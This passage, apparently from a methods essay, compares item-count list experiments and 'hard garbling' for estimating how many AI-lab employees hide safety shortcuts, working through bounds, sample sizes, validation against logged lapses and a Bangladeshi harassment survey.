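| 5 | not possible | 3.0% | | | |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 20% | 80% | 10% |

The fourth and fifth columns come from the same subtractions as in Blair and Imai's test. The last column takes two steps.

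1. All four control items are true of 4.5% of staff. In the five-item half, 3.0% report a five, so they have counted a shortcut. The remaining 1.5% either took no shortcut or are hiding one. If all of them are hiding one, then a third of the shortcut-takers in this group hide (1.5 ÷ 4.5).
2. By assumption, no other group hides at a higher rate. If at most a third hide, there is at most one hidden shortcut-taker for every two who count honestly. Among people with three control items, for example, 10% of staff counted the shortcut, so at most another 5% are hiding one.

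Adding up the last column gives at most 10% hidden shortcut-takers, so the prevalence is between 20% and 30%. Where the calculation would give more hidden shortcut-takers than there are people in the fifth column, the limit is the number in that column.

The original running example gives much worse bounds. Only 0.9% report a count of five, so up to 80% of the shortcut-takers with four control items could be hiding (3.6 ÷ 4.5). Applying that rate to everyone gives bounds of 20% and 100%. The upper bound is useless because the control items are unrelated to taking shortcuts. In Li's simulations of 2,000 respondents, lists of unrelated items also usually gave an upper bound of 100%.

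Related items narrow the bounds on how many staff could be hiding a shortcut, but they also give staff more reason to hide one, because a high count reveals more about the person who reports it. In the table, 87% of the people who report a four in the five-item half have taken a shortcut, compared with 60% on the original list. The share of the five-item half whose honest answer is five rises from 0.9% to 3%.

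The upper bound also depends on very few people. In a survey of 1,000, only about 15 would report the maximum count of five. When fewer than 50 people report the maximum, Li merges the top two groups to get a steadier figure. That would raise the upper bound in the table from 30% to about 49%.

Li applied the method to a 2014 online survey of Californians about two anti-immigrant organisations. After excluding inattentive people, 1,750 respondents remained.

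| | Difference in means (lower bound) | Upper bound | 95% confidence set for the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation X | 36% | 53% | 23% to 80% |
| Organisation Y | 22% | 36% | 10% to 64% |

The estimated bounds are 17 and 14 points wide, but the confidence sets, which account for sampling error, are each more than 50 points wide. Li concludes that at most around half of respondents support Organisation X, which fits the estimated bound, but the confidence set allows a higher share. Across 20 published lists, the widths of the bounds varied a great deal. The bounds tended to be narrow when all the items were of one kind, such as things a firm might do to speed up an investment licence.

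The weaker assumption could still fail at a lab. People who report every control item, including putting off routine tasks, may be relaxed about rules and about admitting lapses, while a meticulous engineer with a low control count may be far more ashamed of the one test they skipped. If meticulous engineers hide shortcuts more often, the true prevalence could be above Li's upper bound.

### The estimate as a lower bound

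A surveyor can treat the estimate as a lower bound on the prevalence of shortcuts, without seeking an upper bound. By the bias formula, if nobody confesses falsely, the combined estimate equals, on average, the true prevalence minus the share of respondents who withhold a direct admission and also leave the shortcut out of their item count. Hiding can therefore only lower the estimate on average. The same is true of the difference in means, which doesn't need a direct question.

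This works only if nothing else raises the estimate. The main threats are critics of the company who claim shortcuts they never took and careless people who guess. Adding a placebo statement to the shorter list deals with random guessing, because guessers then lower the estimate. A smaller threat is that people who would otherwise admit the shortcut deny it after seeing it on their list, and asking the direct question first removes this threat.

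When staff hide shortcuts, the average estimate over many surveys falls, but a single survey can still overestimate prevalence by chance. An estimate of 20% therefore doesn't prove that at least 20% of staff took shortcuts. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors from the estimate gives a lower limit that exceeds the true prevalence in at most about one survey in twenty. The table shows this limit when the true prevalence is 20% and each survey's estimate equals the average over many such surveys.

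| Method | 1,000 respondents, all withholders count honestly | 1,000, half of them hide | 300, all count honestly | 300, half of them hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined estimator, single list | 10.8% | 3.5% | 3.2% | below zero |
| Double list with matched control items | 15.0% | 7.7% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| Direct question alone | 3.9% | 3.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

If nobody confesses falsely, the direct question also gives a fairly precise lower bound. With 1,000 respondents and half of the withholders hiding, the single list does slightly worse than counting the people who confess. A double list does better in every column. The surveyor should choose the method before seeing the results, because picking the highest of several limits would make overshooting the true rate more common.

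### A lapse whose true rate is known

A surveyor could use a list to detect hiding if they already knew how many people should count the sensitive item. Ostwald and Riambau describe a test of this kind, in which Kiewiet de Jonge and Nickerson added a harmless statement that was true of nearly everyone. The average count rose by significantly less than one, so people evidently leave out items even when they have nothing to hide.

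For lab staff, the extra item would have to be a lapse that appears in the lab's records, such as "I merged a code change before its required review". Suppose the logs show that 15% of staff did this in the past year, but the item-count estimate is 9%, or 60% of the true rate. If the same ratio holds for safety shortcuts, an estimate of 12% would imply a true prevalence of 20%.

This is the only check that could directly show that fear leads employees to leave lapses out of their counts, but it depends on their being equally afraid to count a logged lapse and an unreported shortcut, which is hard to arrange. The employer can already find anything in the logs, so an employee who knows about them reveals little by counting a logged lapse. An unreported shortcut may have left no trace, and the employee may want to keep it hidden. A list could therefore capture every logged lapse and still miss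 most of the shortcuts. Conversely, an employee who never noticed the missing review, or forgot it, would make the list look less accurate than it is.

The surveyor would need only the share of invited staff with a logged lapse, and should never receive individual records. Without matching records to responses, however, the surveyor can't tell whether those people replied. Suppose 15% of invited staff have a logged missed review. If 10% of them answered the survey and 20% of everyone else did, only about 8% of respondents would have missed one. Even if every respondent gave an honest count, comparing the survey estimate with the logged 15% would wrongly suggest that almost half of the staff who missed a review were hiding it.

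The check also needs a large sample. With a single list, a lab would need about 6,900 respondents for an 80% chance of detecting that the true figure was 15% rather than the 9% estimated from the list. That is more than Anthropic's whole workforce in September 2026. A double list with matched control items would reduce the required sample to about 1,800.

The team that runs the code-review system would normally hold these records, the security or internal audit team could probably get them, and an outside auditor might have them too. Staff who recognised the item would realise that the surveyor had been in contact with one of these parties, and might wonder what else had been shared. They would have reason to worry if the missed review and the shortcut were on the same list, because a lab that obtained counts linked to names could look up a person's missed review and subtract it from their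 count. The two items should therefore go to separate groups of respondents. The lab could also give its overall figure to an outside auditor before the survey and let the surveyor see it only after the counts were in. That would stop anyone from adjusting the figure later, but it wouldn't reassure an employee who distrusted the auditor.

### Recoding some answers as yes

Chassang and Zehnder (2019), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, study a different way to protect people who fear retaliation. In "hard garbling", respondents answer a direct question, and the survey system changes a random share of "no" answers to "yes" before recording them, but never changes a "yes". Respondents know this, so anyone with a recorded "yes" can say that the system changed their answer.

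An item count also hides individual answers, but only if people follow the instructions. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) argue that it is therefore poorly suited to repeated use at work, because managers could tell their staff to report the smallest plausible number. Once innocent people avoid high counts, a high count becomes more incriminating, and more people avoid it. They also cite Chuang and colleagues' finding that many respondents ignored the instructions, both for item counts and for randomised response, where a dice roll may tell an innocent person to answer yes. Under hard garbling, the system records some yeses even if every employee answers no.

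In the laboratory, Chassang and Zehnder found that hard garbling drew out more information than direct questions did, a result they also report in the published version of *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (2024). Randomised response worked much better than their theory had predicted, and false accusations caused a small but persistent bias.

Boudreau and colleagues used the method at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. They reached 2,245 workers by phone outside working hours, 63% of those they tried to recruit, and asked whether a supervisor had threatened them or had physically or sexually harassed them in the past year. They randomly assigned workers to a direct question or to hard garbling, with 20% of "no" answers changed to "yes". They also varied how much the interviewer chatted first and whether the survey asked for the worker's team, but neither change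 clearly increased reporting.

| Type of harassment | Reported directly, basic survey | Increase from hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points |

Reports of physical and sexual harassment nearly quadrupled in the garbling group. Confusion doesn't seem to explain this. About 9% of the group got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong, and when the researchers recoded all of those workers' answers as no, the increases were still 3.6 to 3.8 points. It is less clear whether the garbling itself caused the increases, because the script also told workers that it was safe to report a problem. Everyone later answered a direct question about supervisors obstructing requests for leave, and reports were no higher in the garbling group. This is evidence against a general rise in trust, but the researchers don't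 consider the matter settled. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, 2026) describes a larger trial, planned to compare garbling rates among 5,377 workers and to ask about fatal accidents, where garbling should make no difference.

Nobody knew how many of the Bangladeshi workers had suffered harassment, and the researchers assumed that none reported it falsely. The workers were also reporting what somebody else had done to them, whereas a lab employee would be confessing and would have less to gain from answering yes.

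For the lab survey, the surveyor would recover the prevalence from the recorded answers with this formula, where g is the share of noes that the system changes:

(share of recorded yeses − g) ÷ (1 − g)

If all 200 shortcut-takers answered honestly and g were 20%, the system would also change about 160 of the 800 "no" answers to "yes". Recorded "yes" answers would then make up 36% of the total, and the estimated share of shortcut-takers would be (0.36 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = 0.20. The surveyor can reduce the noise by fixing the number of changes in advance instead of drawing each one independently. The Bangladeshi survey preassigned two changes in every ten consecutive records.

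| | Item count, single list | Hard garbling, independent changes | Hard garbling, fixed number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error, 1,000 respondents | 5.8 points | 1.9 points | 1.4 points |
| Standard error, 300 respondents | 10.5 points | 3.5 points | 2.6 points |

With independent changes, the item count has about nine times the variance of hard garbling, so 300 garbled answers give a more precise estimate than 1,000 item counts. If half of the withholders still answered no, a garbled survey of 1,000 people would also typically support a higher lower bound, about 9.5% compared with 3.5% for the combined estimator.

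The protection is harder to compare. If the garbled answers leaked, anyone with a recorded yes would have a 56% chance of being a real shortcut-taker. On the five-item list, that figure averages 36% for shortcut-takers, but rises to 60% for those who report a four and 100% for those who report a five. Hard garbling therefore gives less protection on average but never exposes anyone completely, as long as the changes are independent. Fixing the number of changes in each small block weakens this protection. If a block of ten has two preassigned changes and three recorded yeses, the employer knows that at least one is real. Garbling also puts a false admission on record for those 160 people, who would have to explain it if the data leaked.

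Like the item count, hard garbling can't identify the people who still hide. A surveyor could give each method to half of the staff and see whether garbling produced a higher estimate, which would suggest that some people were hiding in their counts. With 500 people in each group, the surveyor would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 24 points. In the running example, the gap would be only 15 points even if every withholder hid in the count and told the truth under garbling.

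The greatest obstacle to hard garbling at a lab is that respondents have to give their true answers before the software protects them. An employee with a shortcut to report has to type yes, then trust that the software changes some other people's noes to yes and keeps no record of the original answers. An item count asks only how many statements are true, so the employee never types which ones. Boudreau and colleagues think an outside organisation can earn the trust hard garbling needs over years of working with the same employees, but that this is harder in a one-off survey. They suggest that randomised response may then be the better choice despite its weaknesses, because respondents control the noise themselves.
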